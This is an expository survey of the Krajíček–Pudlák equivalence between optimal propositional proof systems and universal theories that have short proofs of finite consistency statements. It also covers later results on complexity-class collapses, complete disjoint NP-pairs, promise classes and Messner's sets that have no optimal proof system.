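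The guarantee would also be weaker than consistency. *The Lengths of Proofs* describes inconsistent theories, made known by Rohit Parikh in 1971, whose contradictions are all too long to write out. One example is ordinary arithmetic with three added axioms about a new property I: 0 has it, x + 1 has it whenever x does, and a tower of 2^100 twos does not have it. Counting up from 0 leads to a contradiction. There are much shorter proofs, but even the shortest is far too long to write out, so Con_S(n) is true of this theory for every n that matters in practice.

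Freund (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, objects that Hilbert wanted more than freedom from contradiction. If a theory about infinite sets proves that every number has a property that can be checked case by case, then every number should really have it. Consistency guarantees this, because a counterexample would let S prove both the general statement and its failure. Con_S(n) guarantees it only for numbers up to a certain size. For example, if S can use an m-digit counterexample to refute the statement in m² symbols, then Con_S(10^12) rules out counterexamples of up to about a million digits, but not larger ones.

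Krajíček and Pudlák conjecture that no such universal T exists, even if the polynomial need not be small. Joosten (2006), in *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers*, gives an informal reason to agree. S may have an axiom that set theory remains consistent when some extraordinarily large infinite number is added. It is difficult to imagine how a weak T could handle such an S except by listing all the strings. But Joosten also finds it hard to connect the strength of a theory with the length of these proofs. Krajíček and Pudlák proved in 1989 that a universal T exists if and only if an optimal proof system exists. Given an optimal proof system, T needs only a very weak arithmetic and the axiom that this system is sound.

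## 1989: The Krajíček–Pudlák equivalence theorem

Krajíček and Pudlák found a way to turn a universal theory into an optimal proof system and vice versa, though the two seem to do different jobs. A universal theory has to prove sentences about every consistent theory, including theories far stronger than itself. An optimal system has to have proofs of propositional formulas that are at most polynomially longer than those any other checker accepts. The theorem links nine statements in two groups, and the table gives the main three from each, one group per column.

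| | Short proofs exist | A program can also compute them |
|---|---|---|
| Proof systems | Some proof system for TAUT is optimal. | Some proof system for TAUT is p-optimal. |
| Theories | Some true theory T with finitely many axioms has proofs of Con_S(n) of length polynomial in n, for every consistent S with finitely many axioms. | The same holds, and for each S some program computes the proofs in time polynomial in n. |
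| Tautologies | Some proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all formulas in X, for every sparse set X of tautologies that a program can recognize in polynomial time. | Some algorithm for TAUT is at most polynomially slower than any other correct algorithm on every tautology. |

The statements within each column are equivalent. Those on the right imply those on the left, but nobody knows whether the converse holds.

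A set is *sparse* if the number of its members with at most n symbols grows only polynomially in n. The pigeonhole formulas form a sparse set, since there is just one for each number of holes. The polynomials in the table may depend on S or X, so T might need n² symbols for one theory and n^50 for another.

Krajíček and Pudlák considered only theories with finitely many axioms, which excludes Peano arithmetic and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. In his 2003 lecture notes, Krajíček proves the equivalence between optimal systems and universal theories for all theories whose axioms a program can recognize in polynomial time, including these two.

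### Turning a proof system into a theory

P(T) is a proof system built from a theory T. Conversely, a proof system P gives a theory S(P), which consists of a basic arithmetic and one added axiom stating that P is sound. The basic arithmetic is a fixed, finite list of true axioms, strong enough to verify any polynomial-time computation with a proof of polynomial length. Since P is sound, the added axiom is also true, so S(P) is consistent.

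Cook's method turns any P-proof d of a formula t into a derivation of Taut(t) in S(P) whose length is polynomial in the lengths of d, t and the program for P.

Going from P to S(P) and back gives the proof system P(S(P)), which p-simulates P but may be stronger. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) points out that a theory that proves P sound may have short proofs of tautologies for which P has only long ones. If P is optimal, P(S(P)) is no stronger, because no proof system has proofs more than polynomially shorter than P's.

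### Writing consistency as a tautology

Con_S(n) is a sentence of arithmetic, but a propositional proof system can only prove propositional formulas, so the theorem uses a propositional translation of Con_S(n). For a given theory S and number n, the variables p₁, …, pₙ stand for the bits of a string. A program can check in polynomial time whether the string is an S-proof of a contradiction. For strings of a fixed length, a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates can do the same check, and its size is polynomial in n.

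Each gate gets a variable of its own. If the first gate computes "p₁ and p₂", its equation is g₁ ≡ (p₁ ∧ p₂), and the other gates have similar equations. Let g_k be the output gate, which has the value 1 if the string is an S-proof of a contradiction. The translation of Con_S(n) is the formula

τₙ = (all the gate equations) → ¬g_k.

If S has a contradiction of length at most n, setting the p's to its bits and the g's to the values the gates compute makes τₙ false. If S has no such contradiction, no assignment makes τₙ false. So τₙ is a tautology exactly when Con_S(n) is true.

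The formula τₙ is much longer than the sentence Con_S(n). For n = 1,000, the sentence contains a number with ten binary digits, while the formula has a thousand variables for the string alone, and a million more if the circuit has n² gates. But the formula's length is still polynomial in n, and all lengths in the theorem are measured against n.

The basic arithmetic must also prove that the translation is correct. Krajíček and Pudlák show that finitely many true axioms are enough for it to prove "Con_S(n) if and only if τₙ is a tautology", and that a program can compute these proofs in time polynomial in n.

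### An optimal system gives a universal theory

Suppose P is optimal. Then S(P) is a universal theory. To prove this, take any consistent theory S.

1. Since S is consistent, all the formulas τ₁, τ₂, τ₃, … are tautologies.
2. Define a new proof system Q. It accepts every P-proof, and it also accepts a row of zeros as a proof of τₙ, where the number of zeros is a suitable polynomial in n. Q is sound because all the τₙ are tautologies.
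3. Since P is optimal, it simulates Q. It therefore has a proof dₙ of τₙ whose length is polynomial in n.
4. S(P) verifies that dₙ is a P-proof of τₙ, concludes from its soundness axiom that τₙ is a tautology, and derives Con_S(n).

The whole proof in S(P) has length polynomial in n.

The second step is legitimate because a proof system only has to be sound, whether or not anyone can prove that it is. A row of zeros contains no argument for the consistency of S, and the checker for Q accepts it without verifying that S is consistent. For example, let S be set theory with an axiom asserting the existence of some enormous infinite set. Nobody can prove from the usual axioms that such a theory is consistent. If it is consistent, Q is a proof system, and an optimal P must have short proofs of all the τₙ. Otherwise, Q accepts a formula that is not a tautology, and P does not have to simulate it.

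The argument used the optimality of P only to get short proofs of one sparse set of tautologies, the set of all τₙ. A system with short proofs of every such set therefore also gives a universal theory. An optimal system has these proofs, by the same trick with zeros, so the statement about sparse sets belongs in the same column.

It follows that no explicit list of formulas can be hard for an optimal system. Joosten suggests that this might explain why researchers have struggled to prove strong lower bounds for the ordinary propositional calculus. Lower bounds usually concern a family of formulas that a program can easily recognize, such as the pigeonhole formulas. If an optimal system exists, it has polynomial-length proofs of every such family. Even if NP ≠ coNP, so that some tautologies have no short proofs in any system, no fast program could then recognize an infinite set of these hard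 tautologies.

Krajíček's lecture notes contain a version of this for individual systems. If P simulates extended Frege, then P fails to be optimal exactly when some polynomial-time program produces, for each n, a tautology with at least n symbols such that no polynomial bounds the lengths of the shortest P-proofs of these tautologies. To show that a strong system is not optimal, one can therefore look for a single list of formulas without first inventing a rival system. *Hard tautologies and optimal proof systems* (Krajíček, 1995), the textbook chapter on the theorem, is about candidates for such formulas.

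Krajíček and Pudlák also considered a more lenient comparison of proof systems, in which P has to match Q only on tautologies whose Q-proofs are polynomial in the length of the formula. Some pairs of systems compare differently under this definition, but a best system exists under it if and only if one exists under the stricter definition.

### A universal theory gives an optimal system

Now suppose T is a universal theory. Then P(T), the system in which a proof of s is a T-derivation of Taut(s), is optimal.

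Let Q be any proof system, and let d be a Q-proof of s with m symbols. If T proved that Q is sound, Cook's method would turn d into a P(T)-proof. But T might not prove this. Krajíček and Pudlák avoid this problem by using T to prove statements about the theory S(Q), which has the soundness of Q as an axiom.

1. From d, S(Q) derives Taut(s) in a number of symbols polynomial in m. Call this number q(m). T can write out this derivation and verify that it is correct.
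2. T proves that if s is not a tautology, then S(Q) can refute Taut(s). Some assignment would make s false, and the basic arithmetic in S(Q) could check that assignment in at most r(m) symbols, where r is another polynomial.
3. Combining these, T proves that if s is not a tautology, then S(Q) has a contradiction of at most 10(q(m) + r(m)) symbols. The factor 10 leaves room to join the two derivations.
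4. S(Q) is consistent because Q is sound. Since T is universal, it has a polynomial-length proof that S(Q) has no contradiction of 10(q(m) + r(m)) symbols or fewer.
5. T concludes that s is a tautology.

This derivation is a P(T)-proof of s, and its length is polynomial in m.

In the second step, T proves that every formula with a falsifying assignment has a short refutation, and then applies this theorem to s. This does not require finding a falsifying assignment for s, and none exists because s is a tautology.

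Suppose that q(m) and r(m) are both m², and that T needs n² symbols to prove Con_S(Q)(n). The contradiction in the third step then has 20m² symbols, so the proof in the fourth step has (20m²)² = 400m⁴. For a Q-proof of 1,000 symbols, that is 400 trillion symbols. Such a translation is impractical, but the definition of optimality allows any polynomial increase in length.

For each Q-proof d, T proves only that S(Q) has no contradiction up to a certain length, which is just enough to trust d. A longer Q-proof needs another, longer consistency proof. T can therefore use proofs from systems whose soundness it cannot prove in general.

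The definition of a universal theory allows S to be any theory, but the argument uses only theories of the form S(Q). Krajíček and Pudlák point out that the universal theory T can be simple as well. Robinson arithmetic has a few axioms about addition and multiplication and no induction. If a universal theory exists, then one can be formed by adding to Robinson arithmetic a single axiom of the form "every number passes this test", so the only difficulty is choosing the test.

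Both proofs also work for the right-hand column of the table. If P is p-optimal, a program can compute the proofs dₙ, because it can translate rows of zeros into P-proofs. If a program can compute T's proofs of Con_S(Q)(n), it can also assemble the derivation of Taut(s) from d, so P(T) is p-optimal.

### The fastest algorithm for recognizing tautologies

The last statement in the right-hand column is about algorithms rather than proofs, specifically algorithms that always decide correctly whether a formula is a tautology. Such an algorithm M is optimal if, for every other correct algorithm M′, there is a polynomial p such that on every tautology t, the running time of M is at most p(length of t, running time of M′ on t). The definition does not restrict how long M takes on formulas that are not tautologies.

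M cannot be built simply by running all possible programs side by side and accepting the first answer, because most programs give wrong answers. Leonid Levin showed in 1973 that this plan does work for finding an assignment that makes a formula false, since one can check each proposed assignment by substituting it into the formula. A program that answers "yes, this is a tautology" provides nothing comparable to check.

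*On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with application to proof complexity* (2009) describes the same obstacle for proof systems. If we could efficiently list all the sound and complete systems, we could combine them into an optimal one, but nobody knows how to do so.

Krajíček and Pudlák use the universal theory T to decide which programs to trust. Let M₀, M₁, M₂, … be a list of all programs, where M₀ is a slow algorithm known to be correct, such as one that writes out the truth table. For each i, let Sᵢ be the basic arithmetic with the added axiom "every formula that Mᵢ accepts is a tautology". If Mᵢ accepts only tautologies, then Sᵢ is true and therefore consistent.

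Given a formula w with n symbols, M works in rounds. In round m it does three things:

- It runs each of M₀, …, Mₙ for one more step on w.
- It runs each of the same programs for one more step on each of the numbers 1, …, m, in case one of them outputs a useful T-proof.
- It checks whether some Mᵢ has accepted w and some program has output a T-proof of Con_Sᵢ(L). Here L is a number that M computes from n, i and the number of steps j that Mᵢ took. If both have happened, M accepts w.

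If M₀ finishes before this happens, M gives the answer of M₀.

Suppose Mᵢ accepts w in j steps although w is not a tautology. Then Sᵢ can prove that w is a tautology, by verifying the j steps and applying its axiom, and can also prove that w is not a tautology, by checking an assignment that makes w false. Together the two proofs give a contradiction in Sᵢ, and L is large enough that this contradiction has at most L symbols. But T is true, so if T proves Con_Sᵢ(L), there is no such contradiction, and w must be a tautology. M is therefore always correct.

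M is also fast. Let M′ be any correct algorithm, say Mᵢ in the list. Then Sᵢ is consistent, and by assumption some program M_k computes T-proofs of Con_Sᵢ(L) in time polynomial in L. If n is at least as large as i and k, M runs both programs and accepts w once Mᵢ has accepted w and M_k has produced the proof for the right L. L is polynomial in n and j, so the number of rounds is too, and each round takes polynomially many steps. Only finitely many formulas have fewer than i or k symbols, and a large enough constant in the polynomial covers them.

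If a program immediately accepts every formula, then all formulas are tautologies in its theory, including p ∧ ¬p, so the theory has a short contradiction. T cannot prove that this contradiction does not exist, so M does not use the program. If a program instead makes its first mistake on a formula with a trillion symbols, its theory is also inconsistent, but the shortest contradiction may be very long. T may then be able to prove Con_Sᵢ(L) for the values of L that arise from short formulas, and M can safely use the program on those formulas.

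M would be useless in practice. It runs only the first n + 1 programs on a formula of n symbols, and a program 100 bits long may be around number 2^100 in the list. M would not run that program on any formula shorter than about 10^30 symbols.

To complete the equivalence, we construct a universal theory from an optimal algorithm M. Let S be a consistent theory, and let τₙ be the translation of Con_S(n). M must accept τₙ in time polynomial in n. Otherwise, adding a quick test for whether a formula is one of the τₙ would give a correct algorithm that is more than polynomially faster than M on infinitely many tautologies. The record of M's run on τₙ can therefore serve as a short proof of τₙ. Using the basic arithmetic and the axiom "M accepts only tautologies", we can verify this record and derive Con_S(n), so these axioms form the universal theory.

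Levin's method also gives a decision algorithm for problems like satisfiability, but this algorithm is optimal in a weaker sense. Its worst running time on formulas of length up to n is at most polynomial in that of any other algorithm, though another algorithm may be much faster on a particular formula. The algorithm of Krajíček and Pudlák would have to be at most polynomially slower than any other algorithm on every tautology. They found no simple relation between the two results.

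### Searching for proofs

People who use a proof system usually want to find proofs, not just to know that short ones exist. Krajíček (2021), in *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, asks whether there is a best way to search. He defines a proof search algorithm as a pair consisting of a proof system P and a program that finds a P-proof of any given tautology. One pair is at least as good as another if it is at most polynomially slower on every tautology.

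For any fixed proof system P, a best search program exists. It runs all programs in parallel, as in Levin's method, and tests their outputs with P's checker. This leaves the choice of P, and Krajíček proves that a best pair of proof system and search program exists if and only if a p-optimal proof system exists.

Krajíček is not entirely happy with the definition. Any program A that searches for resolution proofs can be turned into a program B that first checks whether the input is a pigeonhole formula. If it is, B writes down the known short proof in extended resolution. Otherwise, B does what A does. B is exponentially faster on pigeonhole formulas and counts as a better search algorithm under the definition, but its only improvement is a built-in method for proving one type of formula. Krajíček considered definitions that disregard easy formulas of this kind, but he found the resulting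 comparisons unintuitive and was not sure that they would separate the search problem from the existence of a p-optimal system.

The same objection applies to optimal proof systems. The system Q that accepts rows of zeros also just has a list of formulas built in, and the theorem relies on the requirement that an optimal system's proofs be at most polynomially longer than Q's. However, a pigeonhole formula has a short proof that anyone can follow, while the formulas τₙ on Q's list, for a strong theory S, may have no short proof without assuming something about S.

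Krajíček also tried measuring proofs by information instead of time. The information in a proof is the length of a program that prints it, given the formula, plus the logarithm of the program's running time. The smallest value for any P-proof of a formula determines, up to a polynomial, how long the best search takes. If the value is 30 bits, the search takes at least on the order of 2^30 steps, or about a billion. The value can be large even when a formula has a short proof, because that proof may be hard to find. Under some mild conditions, a system is again best by this measure exactly when it is p-optimal.

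### The conjecture

Krajíček and Pudlák could offer little evidence for their conjecture that there is no universal theory, and so no optimal proof system. They constructed an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that all programs may call, relative to which one of the equivalent statements is false. The same statement is true relative to another, already known oracle. So no argument that works for every oracle can settle whether the statement is true.

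Pudlák later gave two reasons for believing the conjecture. The first is that a stronger theory T plausibly gives a system P(T) with shorter proofs of some tautologies, and there is no strongest theory. The second comes from experience with particular proof systems, where allowing a richer class of formulas usually seems to make a system stronger. For constant-depth Frege systems, this is a theorem. Formulas can apparently be made more expressive without limit, so there may be no limit to how efficient proof systems can be.

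Neither reason is very strong. The examples of Hrubeš and of Freund and Pakhomov show that a theory S can prove more than T while T still has short proofs of Con_S(n), so a stronger theory need not give shorter proofs. Pudlák himself writes that belief in a mathematical conjecture rests on subjective feelings, since no experiment can support it.

The conjecture that no optimal proof system exists would imply NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP, because any polynomially bounded system is optimal. It would also imply NE ≠ coNE, the exponential-time version of NP ≠ coNP. Even the weaker claim that no p-optimal system exists would imply P ≠ NP.

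Results about a single theory would be easier to get and still informative. Krajíček's lecture notes show that if T lacks polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n) for some consistent S, then T does not prove NP = coNP. If it did, T would prove that S has no short contradiction whenever a certain short certificate exists, and verifying that certificate in T would give a polynomial-length proof of Con_S(n).

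### Fast consistency provers

Joosten calls a universal theory a *fast consistency prover* and thinks it very unlikely that one exists, but notes that nobody has ruled out even the weakest candidates. When Joosten wrote, nobody had proved that Robinson arithmetic, with no added axiom, is not a fast consistency prover.

Joosten then asks what happens if the same polynomial has to work for every theory S. The bound must still allow for the complexity of S, since its axioms may take a long time to recognize. Suppose a program recognizes the axioms of S in about x^k steps, where x is the length of the sentence. Joosten calls T an *unlikely* fast consistency prover if there is one polynomial p such that, for every such S and every n, T has a proof of Con_S(n) with at most p(n^k) symbols. An unlikely fast consistency prover exists if and only if NP = coNP.

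One direction has a short proof. For each formula A, let S_A be the weak arithmetic S¹₂ with the added axiom "A is a tautology". If A is not a tautology, S_A has a contradiction of length polynomial in the length of A, because an assignment that makes A false refutes the axiom. T can prove this implication for all formulas at once. If A is a tautology, S_A is consistent, and T has a proof that S_A has no contradiction of that length. T can therefore prove that A is a tautology. Recognizing the extra axiom takes linear time, whatever A is, so the same polynomial bounds all these proofs. Every tautology therefore has a polynomial-length proof in P(T), so NP = coNP.

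This fails for an ordinary fast consistency prover. Each S_A could have its own polynomial, so there may be no single polynomial bound that holds for every formula.

The same is true of proof systems. If P simulates every other system with one fixed polynomial, then P is polynomially bounded. For any tautology A, the system that adds A to P as an axiom proves A in about as many symbols as A has. P must then have a proof of A that is at most polynomially longer, with the same polynomial for every A. An optimal system may use a different polynomial for each system it simulates, which is the only reason the existence of an optimal system might be a weaker statement than NP = coNP.

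Joosten proved that no universal theory exists when the axioms need not be quickly recognizable. In a *recursively enumerable* theory, a program can list all the axioms, but there may be no program to tell when a sentence is not an axiom. Let T be any such theory that proves only true sentences. Joosten defines a theory S whose axioms are all the theorems of T and all sentences of the form "if T proves φ, then φ". The proofs of Con_S(n) in T are then longer than any computable function of n.

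Joosten's proof uses a self-referential sentence much like the one in Friedman's lower bound, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives a shorter proof. If T were inconsistent, it would prove "0 = 1", which would then be an axiom of S, so S would have a one-line proof of a contradiction. T can prove this implication. So if T proved Con_S(n) for any n large enough to allow that one-line proof, it would also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it cannot, so for such n, T has no proof of Con_S(n) of any length.

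The construction works because S can use a theorem of T in a single line, even if the shortest proof of that theorem in T is enormous. A program that recognizes S's axioms would have to search for those proofs. If we attach to each axiom its proof in T, a program can recognize the axioms quickly, but the axioms become as long as the proofs and S loses its advantage. For theories with quickly recognizable axioms, no construction can produce such an extreme gap, because T can always prove Con_S(n) in 2^O(n) symbols by listing all the strings.

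Joosten makes a weaker conjecture about these theories, that for every T that proves only true sentences and every exponent k, there is a theory S for which the T-proofs of Con_S(n) are longer than n^k. Here S may depend on k, but showing that T is not universal would require a single S that works for every k.

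## 1989–2003: Complexity classes and the first impossibility results

Krajíček and Pudlák also showed that an unlikely collapse of complexity classes would imply a universal theory, and with it an optimal proof system. Later work showed that a weaker assumption is enough, and derived consequences of an optimal system, some of which also look unlikely. In 1999 Jochen Messner proved that some sets have no optimal proof system, but nobody knows whether TAUT is one of them.

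### A collapse that would be enough

The collapse involves E, NE and coNE, the exponential-time counterparts of P, NP and coNP. A problem is in E if some program solves it in at most 2^(cm) steps on inputs of m symbols, for some constant c. It is in NE if its yes-answers have certificates that a program can check in that time, and in coNE if its no-answers do.

Suppose NE = coNE. The following argument, which goes back to a 1986 paper by Pudlák, gives a universal theory:

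1. Take a theory S and a number n in binary as the input, and ask whether Con_S(n) is true. The input has about |S| + log n symbols, where |S| is the length of S's axioms.
2. If the answer is no, a contradiction of at most n symbols is a certificate for that answer. It is exponentially longer than log n, but NE allows certificates of exponential length. The question is therefore in coNE.
3. By assumption, the question is also in NE. Yes-answers then have certificates too, and some program C checks them in about 2^(c(|S| + log n)) = 2^(c|S|)·n^c steps.
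4. Let T be the basic arithmetic with the added axiom "if C accepts a certificate for S and n, then Con_S(n)". This axiom is true. For each consistent S, T can verify C's run on a certificate and conclude Con_S(n), in length polynomial in n.

For a theory S with 1,000 symbols, the factor 2^(c|S|) is at least 2^1000 if c is at least 1. This size is acceptable because the factor does not grow with n, and a universal theory may use a different polynomial for each S.

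If E = NE, then C can decide the question without a certificate. A program can run C and turn the record of that run into a T-proof in time polynomial in n, so a p-optimal system exists.

### Double exponentials

Messner and Torán (1997) weakened both conditions in *Optimal proof systems for Propositional Logic and complete sets*. EE, NEE and coNEE are defined like E, NE and coNE, but with 2^(c·2^m) steps instead of 2^(cm). An optimal system exists if NEE = coNEE, and a p-optimal one exists if EE = NEE. These conditions are weaker because NE = coNE implies NEE = coNEE and E = NE implies EE = NEE, but nobody knows whether the converses hold.

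The proof does not need theories. List all programs as M₁, M₂, …, and for each i and l consider this claim, where N = 2^(2^l):

"Whenever Mᵢ stops within N steps on an input of at most N symbols, its output is a tautology."

A counterexample consists of an input and an assignment that makes the output false, about N symbols in total. If we write i and l as rows of zeros, deciding whether the claim is true is a problem in coNEE. If NEE = coNEE, true claims therefore have certificates whose length is polynomial in N for each fixed i.

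We can now define a proof system P in which a proof consists of i, l, a certificate for the claim, and an input w. It proves whatever formula Mᵢ outputs on w within N steps. P is sound because the certificate guarantees that this formula is a tautology.

P is also optimal. Suppose Mᵢ computes another proof system Q and takes m^k steps on a proof of m symbols. If l is the smallest value for which N is at least m^k, then N is less than m^(2k), because the possible values of N are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. The length of the whole P-proof is therefore polynomial in m. For a given Q, seven certificates cover all runs of up to 2^64 steps.

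Triple exponentials would not work in this argument, because the value after N would be N^(log N), and rounding up to it could lengthen a proof more than polynomially.

Messner and Torán weaken the assumption further. They show that TAUT has an optimal proof system if coNP contains every set in NP that consists only of strings of zeros and has at most (log log n)² members of length up to n. For n = 2^64, that limit is 36.

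Krajíček and Pudlák asked in 1989 whether, conversely, the existence of an optimal system would imply NE = coNE. The question is still open. Because the weaker condition NEE = coNEE is enough to give an optimal system, a positive answer would mean that NEE = coNEE implies NE = coNE. This would be surprising, since the usual arguments transfer collapses only from smaller classes to larger ones.

### Promise classes

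An optimal system would also provide complete problems for several classes that seem to lack them. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it, as every coNP problem reduces to TAUT.

A simple NP-complete problem is to decide, given a checker C, an input x and a row of t zeros, whether C accepts some certificate for x within t steps. We can reduce any NP problem to this one by attaching that problem's checker and time limit to each input. This works because every checker with a polynomial time limit defines a problem in NP.

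In a *promise class*, a program must satisfy some condition on every input, and it may be impossible to tell from the program's code whether it does. The class UP, for example, consists of the NP problems with a checker that never accepts two certificates for the same input. The problem above is not known to be in UP, because some checkers C do accept two certificates for the same input. We would have to exclude those checkers, and nobody knows how to recognize them quickly.

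A *disjoint NP-pair* is a pair of NP problems, A and B, with no yes-instance in common. Such pairs come up in cryptography. Suppose every coded message has exactly one decoding, which a program can verify. Let A be the question "is bit i of the decoding 0?" and B the question "is bit i of the decoding 1?". A fast program that separates the yes-instances of A from those of B could decode the message one bit at a time.

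*Disjoint NP-Pairs and Propositional Proof Systems* (Glaßer, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) gives an example that looks equally hard because each of its two problems, A and B, is NP-complete, but a polynomial-time program can separate them. In A, a graph has k vertices all joined to each other (a clique). In B, k − 1 colours are enough to colour the graph so that joined vertices always differ. No graph satisfies both conditions for the same k, since the clique alone needs k colours.

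A pair (A, B) reduces to a pair (C, D) if a polynomial-time function sends yes-instances of A to yes-instances of C and yes-instances of B to yes-instances of D. The function may send other inputs anywhere. A pair is complete if every disjoint NP-pair reduces to it.

### Razborov's theorem

Razborov (1994), in *On provably disjoint NP-pairs*, doubted that one could list all the pairs of programs that define disjoint NP-pairs, and so left open whether a complete pair exists. The paper associates a pair with each proof system P, now known as the *canonical pair* of P:

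- SAT* contains all (φ, m) such that some assignment makes φ true;
- REF(P) contains all (φ, m) such that P has a proof of ¬φ with at most m symbols.

Here m is written as a row of m zeros, so a certificate of length m is no longer than the input. Both sets are in NP, and they are disjoint because P is sound. Glaßer and colleagues credit Razborov with the theorem that if P is optimal, its canonical pair is complete.

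To prove it, let P be optimal and let (A, B) be any disjoint NP-pair.

1. By Cook's 1971 theorem, a polynomial-time program translates each input x into a formula g(x) that some assignment makes true exactly when x is in A.
2. If x is in B, it is not in A, so ¬g(x) is a tautology. Define a proof system Q that accepts x together with a certificate for "x is in B" as a proof of ¬g(x). Q also accepts truth tables, so that it has proofs of all tautologies. Q is sound because A and B are disjoint.
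3. P simulates Q. So for every x in B, P has a proof of ¬g(x) with at most r(|x|) symbols, where r is a polynomial.
4. Send x to (g(x), r(|x|)). If x is in A, the result is in SAT*. If x is in B, it is in REF(P).

In the graph example, g produces a formula expressing that the graph has a clique of k vertices, and Q accepts a colouring with k − 1 colours as a proof that no such clique exists. For a graph with 1,000 vertices, this proof is a list of 1,000 colours. Q's soundness is easy to see here, but the argument would work even if no one could prove it.

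The reduction needs only an upper bound on the length of the P-proof, not the proof itself, so P can be optimal without being p-optimal.

Glaßer and colleagues think this counts against optimal systems. They show that a complete pair exists if and only if some program can list pairs of NP-checkers such that every pair in the list is disjoint and every disjoint NP-pair appears in it. One direction has a short proof. Suppose (C, D) is complete. Given any two NP problems and any polynomial-time function f, we can restrict the first problem to the inputs that f sends into C, and the second to those that f sends into D. The restricted problems are always disjoint, and every disjoint pair arises in this way.

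They consider such a list improbable but have not proved that none exists. They also mention that complete disjoint pairs exist in computability theory, where the sets are those whose members a program can list with no time limit. A proof that no complete NP-pair exists would show that NP ≠ coNP. It is not known whether a complete pair would give an optimal system, and oracles exist for both answers.

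### Complete problems for other classes

Messner and Torán use proofs in a similar way to find a complete problem for UP. For a checker C, a time limit and an input length, a formula can express that C never accepts two certificates for the same input. An instance of the complete problem consists of C, the time limit, an input x and a P-proof w of this formula. The answer is yes exactly when w is correct and C accepts a certificate for x. This problem is in UP because a correct w guarantees that C accepts at most one certificate for x.

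The reduction now has to produce w, so P must be p-optimal. If P is only optimal, we could try to move w from the input to the certificate, but then x could have several certificates, one for each proof w, and the problem might not be in UP. NP allows multiple certificates, so this method works for sparse sets in NP, and an optimal P is enough.

The table lists what would give a complete problem for each class. SAT is the set of formulas that some assignment makes true.

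| Class | Promise | Sufficient for a complete problem |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint NP-pairs | No input is a yes-instance of both problems. | an optimal system for TAUT |
| Sparse sets in NP | The number of yes-instances grows only polynomially with length. | an optimal system for TAUT |
| UP | No input has two certificates. | a p-optimal system for TAUT |
| NP ∩ coNP | Every input has a certificate for "yes" or for "no", but not both. | p-optimal systems for TAUT and for SAT |
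| BPP | A randomized program says "yes" with probability at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. | a p-optimal system for the true formulas "for all x there is a y such that A(x, y)" |
| TFNP | Every input of the search problem has a solution, and solutions are quick to check. | a p-optimal system for SAT |

The conditions for complete problems in NP ∩ coNP and BPP come from *Complete problems for promise classes by optimal proof systems for test sets* (Köbler and Messner, 1998). A year earlier, Zenon Sadowski had shown that a p-optimal system for true quantified Boolean formulas would be enough for NP ∩ coNP to have a complete problem.

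In the standard proof system for SAT, which also appears in the table, the proof that a formula is satisfiable is a satisfying assignment. This system is optimal because these proofs are short, but it is probably not p-optimal. Take the formula "x·y = N, and both x and y are greater than 1". A fast test can show that N is not prime without finding a factor, so another proof system could accept the record of that test as a proof that the formula is satisfiable. Translating this proof into the standard system means finding x and y, so if the standard system were p-optimal, there would be a fast method for factoring numbers. Beyersdorff, Köbler and Messner, in *Nondeterministic Functions and the Existence of Optimal Proof Systems*, proved that the standard system is p-optimal exactly when a similarly fast method exists for every search problem that always has a solution.

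The 2003 journal article by Köbler, Messner and Torán, *Optimal proof systems imply complete sets for promise classes*, derives many of these results from the theorem that a promise class has a complete set if and only if one of its *test sets* has a p-optimal proof system. A test set for a promise class is a set that can be used to verify that a program keeps the promise on a given input.

Beyersdorff and Sadowski, in *Do There Exist Complete Sets for Promise Classes?*, start from a set L instead of a promise class. They show that a p-optimal system for L exists exactly when there are complete sets or functions for all the promise classes whose promises can be expressed in L. Finding one promise class whose promise is expressible in TAUT but which has no complete set or function would therefore show that TAUT has no p-optimal proof system.

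Some rows of the table are stronger evidence against such systems than others. Many complexity theorists expect that BPP = P, in which case BPP has complete problems whether or not a p-optimal system exists. Messner and Torán call the result about sparse sets only a weak consequence. Juris Hartmanis and Yaacov Yesha had already found a sparse set in NP that is complete under a more permissive kind of reduction, in which a program may query the set several times.

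### Sets without an optimal system

A proof system for a set L is a polynomial-time function whose range is L. A set is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it. In 1999, Messner proved that no coNE-hard set has an optimal proof system and no E-hard set has a p-optimal one.

The proof, which Egidy (2026) presents in a paper on computing stronger proof systems, constructs a set L whose members are, in effect, statements about their own proofs. It lists all certificate checkers as N₁, N₂, …. L contains only strings of the form 0ⁱ10ᵏ (i zeros, a one and k zeros). Such a string, of length n, is in L exactly when Nᵢ accepts no certificate for it within 2^n steps. L is in coNE because an accepted certificate shows that a string is not in L.

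Suppose P is a proof system for L. Checking P-proofs is a way of checking certificates, so some Nᵢ in the list does it. Consider the strings 0ⁱ10ᵏ for this i.

1. If one of these strings were not in L, then Nᵢ would accept a certificate for it. That certificate would be a P-proof that the string is in L, a contradiction. So all these strings are in L.
2. By the definition of L, Nᵢ accepts no certificate for them within 2^n steps. But P has a proof of every member of L, so its proofs of these strings must take more than 2^n steps to check. If P's checker takes m² steps on a proof of m symbols, the proofs have more than 2^(n/2) symbols.
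3. Let Q be P with one added rule, which accepts each string 0ⁱ10ᵏ, for this i, as a proof of itself. Q is sound by the first step, and its proofs of these strings have n symbols.

For n = 1,000, the Q-proof has 1,000 symbols and the P-proof has more than 10^150. P therefore does not simulate Q, and since P was arbitrary, L has no optimal system. The strings resemble D, the sentence in Friedman's lower bound that is true exactly when it has no short proof. The argument also shows how to compute Q from P, so L has what Egidy calls a recursive jump operator.

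For p-optimal systems, we replace the certificate checkers with ordinary programs, which puts L in E. Given a proof system P, let Mᵢ be the program that searches for P-proofs by Levin's method. As before, all the strings 0ⁱ10ᵏ are in L, and Mᵢ needs exponential time to accept them. If P were p-optimal, some program would translate Q's trivial proofs of these strings into P-proofs in polynomial time. Levin's method would then find P-proofs of them in polynomial time, a contradiction.

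To get from L to all hard sets, Messner used the fact that if L reduces to L′ and L′ has an optimal proof system P′, then L has one too. *Upward Translation of Optimal and P-Optimal Proof Systems* (Egidy, Glaßer and Herold, 2023) also relies on this fact. To prove it, let f be the reduction, and let a proof of "x is in L" consist of x and a P′-proof of "f(x) is in L′". Given any other system Q for L, we can enlarge P′ by counting each Q-proof of "x is in L" as a proof of "f(x) is in L′". Because P′ is optimal, it simulates the enlarged system, so the new system for L simulates Q.

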